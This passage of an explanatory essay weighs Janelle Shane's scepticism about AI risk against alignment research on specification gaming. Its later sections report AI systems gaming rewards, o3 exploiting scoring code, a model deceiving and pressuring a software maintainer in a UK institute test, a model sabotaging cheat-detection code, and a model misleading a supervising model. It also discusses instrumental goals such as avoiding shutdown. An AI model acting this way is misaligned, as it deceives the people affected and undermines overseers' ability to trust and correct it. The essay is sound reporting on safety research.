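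Newer evidence shows that experts are seriously concerned about catastrophes, though not always about extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The five risks they rated most severe included false information and dangerous AI capabilities.

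Opinion on slowing down may also have moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Because the signatories chose to sign, their number doesn't measure opinion in the field. But a slowdown across all companies would be a poor way for any one company to block its competitors.

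Shane was therefore wrong if she meant that most researchers dismiss the possibility, but her claim is better supported if she meant that it isn't their main concern.

### Does the fear distract the public?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. If the warnings distract people, those who read them should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did.

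The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of the severity of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the same ratings rose by 0.11 points, a change indistinguishable from zero.

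These experiments are good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds. But they measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a voter or a newspaper editor sometimes has to choose between them.

An October 2026 poll suggests that Americans hold both concerns at once. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

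### Does it distract lawmakers?

Shane's remark was about regulation, so lawmakers matter more here than newspaper readers. Lawmakers have limited time, and companies can lobby them. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, who researches AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies use talk of extinction to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing.

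Fears of superintelligence distract from present harms only if talk of extinction causes the neglect of those harms, rather than merely occurring alongside it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument on this basis. One version holds that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then led to the fears. It does accept that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms.

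Evidence from late 2023 is mixed on whether fears of superintelligence distract from present dangers. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two weeks after Shane's talk, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, even though extinction had been in the news for months. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

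Funding did not obviously fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Grants to one recipient don't show what happened across the field, and the second grant might have been larger without the talk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question, even after the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

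By 2026, American politics was another explanation for weak regulation. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. That objection is unrelated to extinction, and it can hinder rules on hiring software as easily as it can hinder a pause in AI development.

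## Why do alignment researchers see a warning in the same examples?

Alignment researchers agree with Shane that the AI in her examples did what people asked rather than what they meant. They see a warning in this because they expect more capable systems to find more loopholes, including harmful ones that are too difficult for today's AI. Experiments show that greater capability can make this problem worse, but not that it leads to catastrophe. Recent models have also misbehaved even though they could say that the behaviour was wrong, which Shane's account doesn't explain.

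### The same cases on two lists

In April 2018, the month of Shane's post on surprising algorithms, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, published her own list of specification gaming cases and invited people to add to it. The list grew from 30 cases to about 60 in two years. All eleven cases of gaming in Shane's post appear in a later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, and four of the entries credit Shane by name. The copy also includes cases that Shane showed in Dallas, such as a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing, and a simulated robot that flung its pancake away because it was scored on how long the pancake stayed in the air.

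Krakovna found the length of the list useful in arguments. People who hear about one loophole tend to suggest a way to close it, but after hearing about fifty, they find it harder to believe that designers will think of every loophole in advance.

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain the failures much as Shane does. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. They blame the task description, not the learning algorithm, which did its job well. The disagreement with Shane is about what happens when the algorithms improve.

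### Why a better system can do worse

If an objective is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may never find the loophole and so produce something close to what the designer wanted. But a very good one may find an intricate solution that is nothing like what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that people's skill at specifying tasks has to keep up with the systems' skill at solving them. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that correct specification matters more as people use AI where the stakes are higher.

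Alignment researchers had this worry before today's chatbots existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that was rewarded for seeing no mess and could earn the reward by closing its eyes. They expected such behaviour to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex, because a complicated system has more possible hacks, just as a long program has more places for bugs. They also thought a system might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, which could explain why the problem had received little attention.

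Dario Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, but in 2016 he shared some of Shane's impatience with science fiction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which he co-wrote that year, argues that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to vague speculation. The case for taking specification gaming seriously therefore doesn't depend on expecting a takeover.

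In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether gaming gets worse as AI systems become more capable. They trained systems on flawed objectives in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game, and separately measured the result they treated as the true goal. They then made the systems more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. With five of the nine flawed objectives, more capable systems did worse by the true measure. In four of those five cases, the behaviour changed suddenly once a network reached a certain size.

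In one traffic simulation, researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars on the highway and one merging car all travel at 22 metres per second, so the average is 22. If the merging car stands still and the other 20 travel at 25, the average rises to about 23.8, even though one driver is stuck.

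The experiment shows that greater capability can turn a tolerable objective into a bad one. Five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the flaws in deliberately. With one objective in the Atari game, larger networks also did better by the true measure. The insulin result depends on the choice of true goal. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin, and they did worse only because Pan and colleagues measured the cost of treatment. The sudden changes are more troubling, since tests on a smaller network would have given little warning of them.

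### Newer cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) presents 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. Krakovna, Lehman and Clune are co-authors, and Lehman and Clune also led the collection that Shane drew on in 2018.

One case closely fits the researchers' prediction. In the computer game NetHack, a program had to descend through a dungeon and find a character called the Oracle. Its reward was based partly on a language model's estimate of progress in the game, and it succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time, but without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another creature looked like the Oracle, which the game's software accepted as success. Earlier programs had not found this loophole in the same task. The researchers suspect that the language model's help made the new program better at exploring and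 therefore at finding the exploit.

Greater skill can also remove an exploit when playing as intended earns more reward in the end, which complicates the pattern. In Minecraft, a program discovered that it could make an item appear in its inventory, and collect the reward for crafting it, without crafting anything. The fake items were useless for making better tools, so Dharna and colleagues suggest that a program good enough to reach the later, larger rewards would abandon the trick.

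Many of Shane's examples rely on bugs in a simulation. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such examples are still relevant to the real world, because a bug is just one kind of mistaken assumption and real traffic software can have security flaws that its designers never considered. In a physical example from the 2026 collection, researchers trained a controller to hold plasma, an extremely hot electrically charged gas, steady inside an experimental fusion reactor. The controller succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a heavy strain on the machine. The reactor's physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

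Dharna and colleagues conclude that the better a system is at finding high-scoring solutions, the less people can rely on the usual constraints. Language models have some of the common sense that older programs lacked, but they still game their objectives. Using another AI as a supervisor isn't enough either. In one case, a language model had to write varied programming puzzles for a second model to classify. It added comments falsely stating that the puzzles required certain skills, and the second model relied on the comments instead of checking the code.

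The collection also shows why nobody wants to eliminate surprises altogether. A program that designed quantum experiments produced a form of entanglement that its author had thought impossible with the available equipment, and physicists built on the discovery. Programs that aren't limited by human expectations can produce breakthroughs as well as exploits. Because the editors selected the cases, the collection can't show that gaming is becoming more frequent. The NetHack case is better evidence than the total of 26 because it compares stronger and weaker programs on the same task.

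### Cake or catastrophe

Shane ended her 2018 AI Weirdness post with a reason for optimism. She wrote that "kill all humans" is "really really hard", and that if baking an unbelievably delicious cake would also solve the problem and is easier, machine learning "will go with cake".

This joke contains a serious argument. AI takes the path of least resistance, so a system will choose a terrible solution only if it is easier than the alternatives or worth the extra trouble.

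The researchers' reply is that difficulty depends on who is trying. Suppose a system picks the route with the highest score after subtracting the cost of carrying it out, where the cost covers effort and the risk of failure. In this invented example, the intended route is baking the cake and the exploit is something its designers would hate:

| Route | Score | Cost to a weak system | Net result | Cost to a strong system | Net result |
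|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploit | 15 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The weak system bakes the cake and the strong one takes the exploit, although both have the same objective and the strong one is no more hostile. A system chooses the exploit once it costs less than 7.

Shane's argument still holds if the exploit scores no higher than the cake. If both routes scored 10, even the strong system would bake the cake, because it would lose 4 points for the exploit and only 2 for baking. People could also add a safeguard that deducts another 4 points from the strong system for using the exploit. This would reduce the exploit's net result to 7, below the cake's 8.

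Alignment researchers argue that an AI baker might earn extra points by killing people if this helped it reach an *instrumental goal*, something a system pursues because it helps with many other goals. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any task, including baking, so harming people to get them might lead to more cake. *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, a humorous blog post by Slime Mold Time Mold about Krakovna's list, gives a short version of this argument.

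None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. The numbers in the table are invented, and the real difficulty of killing everybody could still far outweigh any benefit, especially as people would fight back. Gaining power is also useful mainly to a system that plans well ahead and whose objective rewards results beyond its current task. Cheating at NetHack shows that a program will exploit a scoring rule, but not that it has long-term plans. The reply to Shane is only that "too hard" describes a system's present abilities, so it can't guarantee safety once those abilities grow.

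### Does AI know any better?

Shane argues that AI causes harm because it doesn't know any better. In her 2023 talk, published by G-Research, she said that algorithms "don't have agency and can't comprehend what alignment even is". She is right about the falling towers. Dharna and colleagues say much the same about programs that, without knowing it was unwanted, got high scores in NetHack by killing monsters near the entrance instead of pursuing the game's real goal.

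In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes raised its scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. After one such case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its solution respected the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The model could evidently tell what people wanted, so better understanding alone would not have prevented the cheating.

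The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

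The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but attacks did not become less frequent. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

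A model's answer to a separate question shows that it was capable of judging the act harmful, but doesn't prove that it made that judgement during the attack. If knowing better means having that capability, Shane's description no longer fits.

Whether her claim about agency is right depends on what she means by the word. If agency means choosing and carrying out a series of steps towards a goal, the model in the institute's test had it. These studies don't show that a model has wishes or experiences of its own.

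Gaming can also spread beyond the task where it began, unlike in Shane's examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations but left problems in tasks where it acted more independently.

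When the researchers made a small change to the training instructions, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. They think the model had learned to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat removed the association. This resembles Shane's account of Sydney, in which a chatbot continues the kind of story it seems to be in. It also means that a flaw in one set of programming tasks can affect a model's general behaviour.

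### What keeps the risk low

The recent studies support Shane's view that these failures come from training and task design. METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks but in under 1% at a larger set of other tasks. METR thought a likely reason was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The researchers with the misleading puzzle comments solved their problem by hiding the comments from the classifier. None of these failures required a machine to turn against its makers, and people could often fix the particular fault once they had found it.

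Her view that AI is not yet capable of a catastrophe also has expert support. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

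METR's judgement is close to the cake argument because it rests on catastrophe still being too hard for models to cause. Both arguments weaken as models improve, because limited capability will offer less protection. Safety will then depend more on safeguards and training, which METR did not think were the main reason for the low risk.

Shane would direct more of the alignment effort at people. When someone in Dallas asked whether alignment work held lessons for human organisations, she compared an algorithm with a faulty objective and too few constraints to companies that seem to maximise profit and neglect other things that matter. She suggested applying alignment to the people who use and deploy algorithms.

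This would address a problem that technical work can miss. If a company wants clicks above all, a recommendation system that delivers them is aligned with the company but may still harm the public. Dharna and colleagues also say that alignment is not purely technical, because somebody has to decide whose values a system should follow, and they want the public to have a say. But good intentions among the people in charge are not enough. In the UK institute's test, the model attacked a stranger's project even though the institute had no wish to harm it.
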